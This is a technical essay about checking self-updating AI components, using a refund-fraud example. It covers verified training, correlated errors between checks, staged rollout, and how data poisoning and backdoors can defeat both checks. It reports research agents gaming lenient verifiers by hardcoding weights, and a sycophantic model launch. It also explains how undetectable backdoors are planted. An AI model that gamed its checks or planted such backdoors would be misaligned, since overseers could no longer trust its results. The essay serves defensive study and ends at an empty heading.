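Rerunning a whole training process doubles the work, so several recent schemes try to avoid doing it or to limit what the checker has to do. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, use refereed delegation, in which a client pays two or more trainers for the same job and needs only one of them to be honest. The client, or somebody else with little computing power, acts as referee:

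1. Both trainers run the job and send a digest of the final weights. If the digests match, the referee accepts the result.
2. If they differ, each trainer sends digests from points along the way. The referee finds the last point where they agree, and the trainers rerun the stretch after it with more frequent digests. With 20 digests per round, three rounds are enough to find the disputed step among 8,000.
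3. The referee compares digests of every operation within that step and finds the first one on which the trainers disagree.
4. If the trainers had the same inputs but report different results, the referee carries out that single operation and sees who is right.

The reruns in step 2 add less than 6% to each trainer's work, and the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources that running the model would take. This only works if honest trainers get identical results, so Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order of additions. The guarantee fails if all the trainers are dishonest, and if they agree on the same wrong result, no dispute arises.

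Donaghy and colleagues, who work at the same company, extended RepOps to train a language model with 1.6 billion weights that anyone can audit. They published the data, the code, a digest for every step and the full state of the model every 100 steps. An auditor can replay a single step on one ordinary computer and check that the digest matches. Replaying the whole run would take too much computing for any one auditor, so the plan is for many people to check different steps. Training was about five times slower than with normal software. Partly for that reason, the model was trained on only a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and it does worse on benchmarks.

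Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, check a random sample of steps while training is still running. A program on the trainer's machine writes a signed record of each step, with fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after. It then replays about 1% of the steps to see whether the recorded data really produced the recorded change. If a checker replays each step with probability $p$ and $k$ steps are false, the chance of catching at least one is

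$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Checking 1% of steps gives a 63% chance of catching a trainer who falsifies 100 steps and a 95% chance for 300, but only a 1% chance for a single false step. In their tests, Liu and Sharma spread the false data evenly over the run and caught nearly every attack large enough to poison a model. Donaghy and colleagues object to random checks because a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. An attacker who put them all into one step would usually escape detection, although it is less clear that the backdoor would last until the end of training. The scheme also depends on the trainer being unable to tamper with the recording program, which runs in disguised form on the trainer's own machine.

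Cryptographic proofs need neither an honest trainer nor a protected program, but they are far more expensive. Arun and colleagues put the cost at 10,000 times the original computation or more. *Seal, Then Sample* reduces it by proving only a random part of the work:

| Scheme | What a pass shows | Largest test | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | An auditor got identical weights | 117 million weights | 1.2–1.4 times the time for the trainer, 1.3–1.7 for the auditor |
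| Arun and colleagues | The result is right if one trainer is honest | Fine-tuning with 8 billion weights | 2.3 times the time per run, and at least two runs |
| Donaghy and colleagues | The replayed steps are right | 1.6 billion weights | About 5 times the time |
| Liu and Sharma | A random 1% of steps are right | 2 billion weights | Up to 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory |
| *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) | Five of 163 parts of one model run are right | 70 billion weights, no training | 13.9 hours to run and prove, 46 seconds to check |

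The refund shop doesn't need any of these schemes when the update is a threshold. One of them could be worthwhile if the update were a new set of weights for the scoring model and the shop had bought the training from another company. It would be less useful if the shop's own learner had produced the weights, because rerunning the training would repeat an honest mistake exactly.

### The guard gets 0.77

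A refit avoids some of the learner's mistakes because it uses different data. Suppose the guard takes 3,000 of its own requests that were not used to choose or test the 0.72 threshold. Staff investigate all 120 that scored between 0.72 and 0.80. The guard then looks for the lowest threshold, in steps of 0.01, that keeps extra fraud losses within its limit. The limit is €2,000 per 10,000 requests, so 3,000 requests allow €600, or two frauds at €300 each.

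Staff find four frauds, with scores of 0.79, 0.78, 0.765 and 0.73. A threshold of 0.77 would pay two of them, and 0.76 would pay a third. The refit therefore gives 0.77.

| Compared with 0.80, on 3,000 requests | Threshold 0.77 | Threshold 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra automatic payments | 45 | 120 |
| Staff time saved | €540 | €1,440 |
| Frauds paid | 2 | 4 |
| Extra fraud losses | €600 | €1,200 |
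| Extra fraud losses per 10,000 requests | €2,000 | €4,000 |

The two thresholds give the same decision on 2,925 of the 3,000 requests. The other 75 include two frauds, which put 0.72 over the limit. The 0.05 difference between the thresholds does not show that 0.72 exceeds the limit. If no request had scored between 0.72 and 0.77, the thresholds would have given identical decisions, and the refit would have been no reason to refuse 0.72.

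A small difference can also be serious. If the scoring model gives exactly 0.75 to every lost-parcel claim without a courier's report, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.76 might change the decision on hundreds of requests. A guard that accepted any value within 0.03 of its own would get both cases wrong. Comparing values makes even less sense for neural networks, because two networks with completely different weights can make the same decisions.

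The refitted value is also unreliable because it depends on very few frauds. If frauds occur at the earlier rate of twelve per 10,000 and are spread evenly over the range, a sample of 3,000 requests contains 3.6 on average. About 27% of such samples would give a threshold of 0.77 or higher, and about 30% would let 0.72 pass. Even a sample with no frauds wouldn't be enough to accept 0.72 with 95% confidence, because the true average could still be three frauds per 3,000 requests. The guard would need about 4,500 requests with no frauds.

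The guard can get a clearer answer by looking up the scores of all the frauds that the shop has confirmed, instead of searching a sample of requests for frauds. Suppose the shop handled 50,000 requests last year, and 60 of the confirmed frauds scored between 0.72 and 0.80. That is 12 frauds per 10,000 requests, or a loss of €3,600. Allowing for chance, the loss is between about €2,700 and €4,500, which is clearly above the limit. The true loss may be higher, because the list includes only frauds that somebody discovered.

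There is now good reason for the guard to keep 0.80 while the shop settles the disagreement. It shouldn't switch to 0.77 yet, because that value is a new candidate and has to be tested on fresh cases.

### A system that rechecks its results blind

*Infinity Machine* by Ganesan (2026) describes a research agent that checks its best solution by a second method. In its autonomous mode, one agent picks an open problem and writes a verifier, a program that scores solutions. The system tests the verifier on cases with known answers, and a second agent tries to fool it. Other agents then search for a solution. At the end, a fresh agent receives only the problem and the best solution and writes its own checker. The system compares the checker's result with the verifier's.

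Ganesan ran this mode three times in October 2026, at $7.59 to $9.97 per run. The first run searched for the largest set of code words that meets certain conditions, and the blind check confirmed a set of 223 words for $0.19. All three runs tied the known record, and the blind check agreed with the verifier each time. This shows that such a check is affordable, but not how often it would catch a false result, because it was never given one.

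The agent that tried to fool the verifier made the most useful discovery. In the first run, the system was going to treat a set of 215 words as the record, but this agent found that somebody had already published a set of 223. Otherwise, the system could have rediscovered a public result and reported it as new. A blind check of the solution wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because the set of words was valid either way.

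None of the checks caught a mistake in the second run. The task was to find a network that sorts 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. The agent that wrote the task entered the scoring range backwards, so a network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The system had tested whether the verifier counted comparisons correctly, but not whether fewer comparisons gave a higher score. The auditing agent assumed the range worked as intended. The agent that wrote the final report noticed an inconsistent number but didn't find the cause.

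The blind check couldn't have helped, because it only receives the solution with the highest score. If the search had found a network with 179 comparisons, the system would have ranked it below worse ones and never sent it for checking. The refund guard could have the same problem if the gate gave worse thresholds higher scores, since the guard would receive only the thresholds that the gate released. A simple remedy is to run the gate's test on a known good threshold and a known bad one, and see which scores higher. Ganesan recommends a similar test.

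Ganesan also reports faults in verifiers that a human operator had prepared for earlier problems. The agents exploited lenient scoring four times. One task was to add numbers with the smallest possible neural network, and an agent got the weight count down to one by rewriting four other weights as constants in the code. In a chip-design task, the evaluator read the number of design errors from the first round of wiring instead of the last. In two of the four exploits, the agents had openly described the trick in their notes or reports, so reading those is an easy extra check.

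### How banks validate models

Banks have required independent checks of their models for much longer. From 2011, the main US guidance was SR 11-7, which applied to models such as credit scores. Under it, people who hadn't developed a model were supposed to validate it by examining whether its design made sense, monitoring it in use and comparing it with alternatives, and comparing its predictions with what happened. The guidance called the principle "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, are independent enough to judge it fairly and have enough influence to get it changed.

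Comparing a model with alternatives is close to reaching a conclusion by another method, and comparing predictions with outcomes resembles a backtest. Examining the design has no direct equivalent among the four kinds of re-derivation. For the refund agent, a validator would ask whether one score that ignores photographs is a sensible basis for automatic payment. Refitting the threshold doesn't address that question, so a person should consider it before the guard starts to adopt updates.

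On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued jointly with two other bank regulators. The new guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Domino, a software company, it keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation.

The new rules are looser in other ways. The consulting firm KPMG notes that banks no longer have to review models at least once a year, and the amount of testing now depends on a model's risk. A bank may also use a model before validation is complete if it has an urgent business need and strict controls. According to Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), one of the regulators said that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism".

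The guidance also explicitly excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. If a large bank ran the refund agent, the guidance would probably cover an ordinary statistical model that scores the requests, but not the language-model agent that uses the scores. The bank would need its own rules for the agent.

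Bank validation also usually depends on models changing slowly enough for people to review each version. A learner that proposes a new threshold every week would overwhelm that process. The shop could automate the recount and the refit, and ask people to review the design only when the scoring model or the purpose changes. But it would also have to watch for the risk that several models can fail together if they rely on the same assumptions, data or methods, which the Federal Reserve guidance treats as a separate risk.

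## Make the second check fail differently from the first

If the release gate and the spending guard miss the same harmful updates, the second check adds work but no safety. When both checks miss an error for the same reason, this shared failure is harder to notice than a disagreement because both approve the update.

Suppose each check misses a share $p$ of harmful updates. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if a miss by one check makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 if they always miss the same updates. The share that both miss is

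$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If each check misses 10% of harmful updates ($p = 0.1$), 1% get past both checks when their errors are independent and 3.7% when the errors have a correlation of 0.3. The guard therefore catches 90% of the harmful updates that get past the gate if the errors are independent, 63% if the correlation is 0.3, and none if it is 1.

The two checks will rarely be equally accurate. For miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula

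$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

A second check that differs more from the first can be the worse choice if it misses more harmful updates overall. If the gate misses 10% of harmful updates, a guard that misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.1 between their misses, leaves 3.2% undetected. A guard that misses 5% with a correlation of 0.3 leaves 2.5%.

Checks that err differently also block more good updates, since an update has to pass both. If each check wrongly rejects 10% of good updates, the pair rejects 19% when the errors are independent and 10% when they always coincide.

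### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s under the name N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

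Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on one million further cases and compared the results with a reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right in more than 99% of cases.

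According to a recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times if their failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together. The shared faults were mostly subtle. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. Students who had never met made the same mistakes, and the programs that failed together came from both universities.

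Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the method, and several of his former students objected that the experiment was small, that the programs had too little testing, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own experiment, where only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which again found that failures weren't independent. A better process might have reduced the overlap, but nobody had run the controlled comparison needed to show it. Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence failed for this program and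 that nobody should simply assume it for others.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used the original specification and ended up with 48 programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them. Using a different agent helped only a little. When both programs in a pair had failures, they failed on exactly the same cases in 65% of pairs from the same agent and 55% of pairs from different agents.

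Voting was still useful. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting mostly removed the faults that were unique to one program and left the shared ones. The refund shop can also expect some benefit from a second check whose errors overlap with the first's, but it can't calculate the combined miss rate by multiplying the two individual rates.

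### Language models often make the same mistakes

If both checks use language models, the evidence suggests that choosing two different models helps separate their errors, but not much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%.

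Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right, so a fair measure has to remove that agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from accuracy alone. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full measure also takes into account how much probability each model gives to each answer.

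Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a more capable Llama model as 67% correct. A guard built on the same model as the gate could likewise be too lenient towards the gate's reasoning.

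Part of the overlap may come from the questions, since the few that accurate models still get wrong may be unusually hard or have the wrong answer marked as correct. But difficulty explained little of it in Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

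$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so unanimous approval was much weaker evidence than it looked.

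A lower correlation doesn't guarantee fewer joint misses either. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to decide whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the builder should measure the specific pair instead of relying on the models coming from different companies.

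With three or more checks, even knowing the correlation for every pair isn't enough. Suppose there are four faults, A to D, and each check misses two of them:

| | Check 1 misses | Check 2 misses | Check 3 misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of checks | A, B | A, C | A, D | A |
| Second set of checks | A, B | A, C | B, C | none |

In both sets, every pair of checks shares exactly one miss, so the pairwise correlations are identical. But one fault gets past all three checks in the first set, and none does in the second. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the checks fail together. In one of its tests, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of the mathematics problems, about two and a half times the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. That is only 17 problems, so the exact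 ratio is uncertain.

### Separate what the checks have in common

Two checks can share much more than a model. The table gives an example of each source of shared failure in the refund agent.

| What both checks share | An error that both could miss | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The shop's ledger leaves out frauds that nobody reported | Use the bank's dispute records for one check |
| Base model | Both models accept a convincing but false story | Use a fixed rule or a person for one check, or at least another model |
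| Code | A shared library reads cents as euros | Write the second calculation separately, with different tools |
| Test cases | Neither test includes claims about broken goods | Draw the second set from other dates and kinds of claim |
| Author | One person assumes that a courier's report proves a loss | Have somebody else write the second check |
| The other check's answer | A language model sees "passed" and repeats the gate's mistake | Record the guard's answer before it receives the gate's |

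These remedies aren't equally effective. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages and with three kinds of prompt. They measured how much of the gain that independent errors would give was achieved by a majority vote of three programs. The vote achieved 27% of that gain when all three programs came from the same model and 44% when the models differed. Mixing programming languages raised the figure from 37% to 44%, and mixing prompts raised it only from 41% to 44%. A guard that uses the gate's model with a reworded prompt therefore adds little as a second check. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, where a second check would be most useful.

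Splitting one dataset in two does little by itself. When Gorbett and colleagues trained each probe in a pair on a separate half of the data, their correlation fell by 0.04 for one type of probe and didn't fall for the other. The share of joint misses stayed the same for both types. The halves came from the same datasets, so they probably had the same gaps. For the shop, a random split of the ledger would prevent both checks from fitting the same chance pattern, but neither half would contain the frauds that nobody reported.

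A second author helps only if the instructions leave room for a different approach. Knight and Leveson criticise the specification in their opponents' experiment because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which made the programs very similar. The guard's author should get the refund policy and the limit on fraud losses, but not the gate's method. The instructions must also be clear, because a second author may well misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way as the first. Some of the shared failures in Ron and colleagues' experiment came from an ambiguity about how to measure an angle.

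Finally, the guard should reach its own answer before it sees the gate's. The models in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment wrote much weaker tests after they had seen the faulty code, and a gate's report could mislead a guard in a similar way. The guard eventually needs that report to recount the gate's results. A simple solution is to give the guard the proposed threshold first, store its answer where the guard can't change it, and then release the report.

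### Evidence that comes back as a second opinion

Two checks that start out independent can become dependent by exchanging results. Suppose the gate approves a threshold of 0.72 after testing it on 1,000 requests. The guard records this approval as evidence for the threshold, and the gate later treats the guard's record as independent confirmation. This double-counts the evidence, because both approvals rest on the same 1,000 requests.

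Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model this process for people and a language model that learn from each other. The mathematics works equally well for two components that estimate an unknown quantity, such as the fraud rate. In each round, each component makes a new measurement and combines all its own measurements with the other's latest estimate, as if that estimate were independent. Let $p_t$ be the amount of evidence that each has gathered by round $t$, and $q_t$ the amount that it counts in total. Then

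$$q^{\text{guard}}_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_1 q^{\text{gate}}_t, \qquad q^{\text{gate}}_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_2 q^{\text{guard}}_t.$$

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ represent how much each component trusts the other. At a weight of 0, a component ignores the other's estimate, and at 1 it counts that estimate as much as its own evidence.

Suppose both weights are 1 and each measurement is one unit of evidence. After ten rounds, each component has made ten measurements, so there are 20 units between them, but each component counts 55. They have passed the guard's first measurement back and forth so often that the guard now counts it five times.

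If $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is at most 1, both estimates approach the truth in the long run, although the components can be far too confident before then. If the product is above 1, old evidence multiplies faster than new evidence arrives, so early errors persist and the estimates settle on a wrong value.

With one gate and one guard, this happens only if at least one of them gives the other's results more weight than its own. It happens more easily when one gate exchanges results with many guards that don't exchange results with each other. With $n$ guards, the condition is $n\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$, so with ten guards, weights of about 0.32 are enough.

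The model assumes that no component detects when its own evidence comes back to it. The shop can make this detectable by attaching the IDs of the underlying requests to every result. The gate can then check whether the guard's approval rests on the gate's own 1,000 requests and, if so, leave the approval out. If the guard has also examined 400 other requests, the gate can count those once.

### Poisoned data and hidden backdoors

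An attacker can make both checks fail together by corrupting something they share. Suppose the attacker secretly relabels as honest 40 of the 60 confirmed frauds between 0.72 and 0.80 in the shop's ledger. The ledger now shows a loss of €1,200 per 10,000 requests instead of €3,600. The learner proposes a threshold of 0.72 because the range looks safe, and the guard finds that the loss is well within its €2,000 limit. Refitting the threshold, however carefully, would repeat the error because it would use the same corrupted labels.

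The guard needs at least one source that the attacker can't change, such as the bank's own list of disputed payments. The shop should also be able to trace when and how each record entered the ledger. Chen and colleagues point out in their survey of self-evolving agents that harmful influence can stay dormant across sessions, so the tampering may be much older than the update it affects. Screening isn't enough, since Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that harmful training data can pass it.

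A threshold is a single number and has no room for a hidden rule. A new scoring model could contain a backdoor, for example one that gives a score of 0.99 to any claim with a certain secret pattern. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that some backdoors are practically impossible to detect. They give two main constructions:

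- The first works for any model. The attacker adds a hidden test for a valid digital signature in the input, and a signed input gets the answer the attacker wants. Someone who can only submit inputs and see the answers can't feasibly find a single input where the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures. Someone who can inspect the model itself might still find the hidden test.
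- The second withstands inspection, but the proof covers only certain simple networks whose training relies heavily on random numbers. The attacker follows the normal training method on the given data but chooses the random numbers specially. Even with the complete network and the training data, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honest network. This assumes that a particular mathematical problem, related to those behind lattice cryptography, is hard to solve.

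The theorem means that a guard can't rule out a backdoor by testing a scoring model on more cases, though it doesn't show that every backdoor is undetectable or that the second construction works for large language models. Repeating the training could remove the second kind of backdoor if the guard uses clean data and its own random numbers, but using the attacker's random numbers would reproduce the backdoor exactly.

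Some later defences remove a backdoor without having to find it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that some correct answers can be worked out from the answers to other questions. In the simplest case, the correct answer is a linear function, with $f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r)$ for any $r$. The defender chooses $r$ at random, asks the model about $x + r$ and $r$, and subtracts the second answer from the first. The random shift almost always destroys any pattern the attacker put in $x$. The paper proves that this works, but only for problems where the correct answers have a suitable known structure. Whether a refund claim is honest almost certainly doesn't follow such a formula, so the shop would do better to limit the damage with a fixed cap on automatic refunds that the scoring model can't change.

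### Insert known faults and count the misses

The builder can measure how often both checks fail together by giving them updates that are known to be harmful. Software testers do something similar in mutation testing, where they make small changes to a correct program and count how many the tests catch. Nogueira and colleagues did this with their own tests, which caught 86.1% of the changes on average. Some of the changes the tests missed didn't affect the program's behavior, so the tests missed less than 13.9% of the real faults.

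For the refund agent, the test could work as follows:

1. Someone who wrote neither check prepares 200 harmful updates. They include thresholds that are too low, results in the wrong units, a scoring model that doesn't match its digest, and thresholds fitted to a ledger with relabelled frauds.
2. The same person adds 200 sound updates, because a check that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect result.
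3. The gate and the guard examine all 400 in a copy of the system that can't make payments. Neither receives the other's answers, and the guard also examines the updates that the gate rejects.
4. The builder counts the misses of each check and of both together.

Suppose the 200 harmful updates give this result:

| | Guard catches | Guard misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate catches | 168 | 12 | 180 |
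| Gate misses | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Each check misses 10% of the 200 faults. If their errors were independent, both checks would miss about two of the same faults, but they both miss eight (4%), which gives a correlation of 0.33 between their errors. With so few joint misses, the true joint miss rate for faults like these could be from about 1.7% to 7.7%.

The builder should then look at each of the eight joint misses. If all involve the relabelled ledger, a better language model won't help, but the bank's records might. If they are spread over many kinds of fault, the checks may share a model or a mistaken assumption. After fixing the cause, the builder needs new faults for the next test, because both checks could become good at catching only the old ones.

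The result depends on how well the inserted faults represent real ones. Knight and Leveson suspected that people who write tests tend to overlook the same difficult cases as the programmers, and the person who invents the faults could overlook them too. Past incidents are therefore a valuable source of faults, especially harmful updates that passed both checks.

This method cannot demonstrate very low rates of joint failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs. Even to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 harmful updates gets past both checks, the shop would need to insert about 30,000 faults without a joint miss. It can reasonably aim for a joint failure rate of a few percent and limit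 the harm from the updates that still get through.

When both checks use language models, the shop can also find some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues present each model separately with two statements, exactly one of which is true, such as "the parcel arrived" and "the parcel did not arrive". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this method gave a lower bound of 2% to 11% without an answer key. It can't detect cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, so a good result is no substitute for testing with inserted faults.

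## Adopt in stages and settle disagreements

In the test with inserted faults, eight of 200 harmful updates got past both the gate and the guard. If the guard switched every payment to a new threshold at once, the shop would bear the full loss from each of these updates. To limit the loss, the guard adopts updates in stages. It first runs the new version without letting it act, then uses it for a small share of payments, and finally for all of them.

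Lonkar's four states work well for tracking an update through this process, with the guard's own check added to the second:

| State | In the refund example | What moves the update on |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The gate has frozen the proposed threshold | It passes the backtest and fixed requirements such as permissions |
| Audit-passed | The guard examines the threshold but still uses 0.80 | The guard's own check confirms it, and a shadow run reveals no fault |
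| Canary | The guard uses the threshold for some customers | It meets criteria that the shop set before the trial |
| Committed | The guard uses the threshold for all customers | A later update replaces it |

Each receiving component should keep its own record of an update's state, because the same update can be committed in one component and only audit-passed in another. If an update fails before it is committed, the component keeps or restores the incumbent.

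### When the gate approves and the guard refuses

The gate released the threshold of 0.72, but it never got past the second state because the guard's refit gave 0.77. The guard keeps 0.80 while the shop investigates why the two values differ. It shouldn't use their average, 0.745, because neither component has tested it.

The disagreement could come from an error, different data, different costs and limits, or a different method. The shop can find out which by changing one thing at a time:

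1. Each component reruns the other's calculation on the other's cases. If the results don't match, one of them has made an error, and the shop should fix that first.
2. Each component applies its own rule to the other's cases. If its decision changes, the data explain at least part of the gap.
3. Each component applies the other's rule to its own cases. If its decision changes, the costs or limits matter.
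4. If the components still disagree with the same cases, costs and limits, the methods differ. For example, one may estimate fraud from disputes and the other from full investigations.

For 0.72, the second and third steps give this result per 10,000 requests:

| | Gate's rule: net gain above zero | Guard's rule: extra fraud losses of at most €2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate's cases | +€1,200, release | €3,600, refuse |
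| Guard's cases | +€800, release | €4,000, refuse |

The decision depends on the rule, not the cases, so the owner has to decide whether to keep the €2,000 limit on fraud losses. If the limit stays, the guard refuses 0.72.

The guard's own value of 0.77 can't simply be adopted as a compromise either, because the gate's rule would reject it. On the guard's 3,000 requests, 0.77 saved €540 of staff time but lost €600 to fraud. One fewer fraud would have meant a net gain of €240, so the sample is too small to decide. Suppose the gate and the guard test 0.77 on fresh cases and find extra fraud losses of €1,350 and a net gain of €450 per 10,000 requests. Then 0.77 passes both rules and, at 50,000 requests a year, is worth about €2,250 a year to the shop.

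The shop should agree on the default before a disagreement arises, because people can let good numbers override a doubt that is harder to measure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case. Before an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, offline tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company launched it because of the users' response, and the model flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and committed to blocking future launches over such doubts even if the measurements look good.

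The offline tests didn't measure sycophancy, and the trial didn't have the right signals to detect it in enough detail, so the experts had evidence that the other checks didn't provide. We can't infer from one case how often the dissenting check is right, but keeping the old version for a few more days usually does little harm, so it's a good default.

### Two valid values that clash

Components with different purposes can reasonably use different values. The shop's foreign branch has more fraud, so its guard could stay at 0.80 while the home guard moves to 0.77. No request passes through both guards, so the difference causes no conflict.

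The agent's approval step and the home guard both handle the same requests. If the agent uses a threshold of 0.72 and the guard uses 0.77, the agent tells a customer with a score of 0.74 that the refund is approved, and the guard then blocks the payment. This mismatch would affect 250 of every 10,000 requests, or about 24 a week. The agent might also keep retrying the blocked payments, and the learner might count them as failures and propose another change.

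Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Heterogeneous-Unsafe Configuration Parameters in Cloud Systems*, looked for faults of this kind in five data-processing systems. They called a setting unsafe if the system worked when all machines had the same value but could fail when the values differed. A simple example is a machine that encrypts its messages while the recipient doesn't decrypt them. Both settings are valid, so neither machine can detect the problem by checking its own. Ma and colleagues reran the systems' existing tests with mixed settings. Their tool flagged 57 settings, and a manual review confirmed 41 of them. In one of the less obvious cases, a machine with a high bandwidth limit could overload one with a low limit, which then failed to report its progress in time.

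The refund shop can test its thresholds the same way, by running whole requests through the agent and the guard with equal and unequal values. It needs this test even if the two values will eventually match, because they can differ during a staged adoption. The simplest remedy is to have the agent wait for the guard's decision before telling the customer anything, and to have the guard send blocked requests to staff. The stricter threshold then applies, and the agent doesn't promise a refund that the guard goes on to block.

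### Shadow running

In shadow mode, a new version logs what it would have done while the old version continues to act. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using shadow mode after offline tests and before a canary release, and moving to full use only after the operator has tested monitoring and rollback. Lonkar considers shadow mode more suitable than a live trial for some agents that can change records or trigger actions elsewhere, such as one that pays refunds.

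If the guard tests a threshold of 0.77 in shadow mode for four weeks, it processes about 3,850 requests, of which about 58 should score between 0.77 and 0.80. Staff decide these as usual, so the shop can compare their decisions with automatic payment at no risk. If the log contains 580 such requests, something is wrong with the scores or the guard's code. The test can't show how customers would react to faster payments, because payments aren't any faster during the test.

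When a component adopts new files everywhere at once, one bad file can cause a widespread outage. This happened on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. Its bot detector uses a machine-learning model, and another system regenerates the file listing the model's inputs every few minutes. According to Cloudflare (2025), a database change caused that system to list more than 200 inputs instead of about 60. The software that read the file had a limit of 200 and crashed. Much of the traffic failed for about three hours, until engineers stopped the new files and restored an earlier one.

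Cloudflare now releases such files gradually, starting with the least critical customers, and rolls back automatically if problems appear. A machine that can't read a new file keeps the old one. The refund guard should do the same. If the old file is missing too, the bot detector lets traffic through unchecked, but the guard should send all requests to staff. Staging doesn't have to be slow, since one of the company's systems started more than 50 staged releases in one week.

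### The canary

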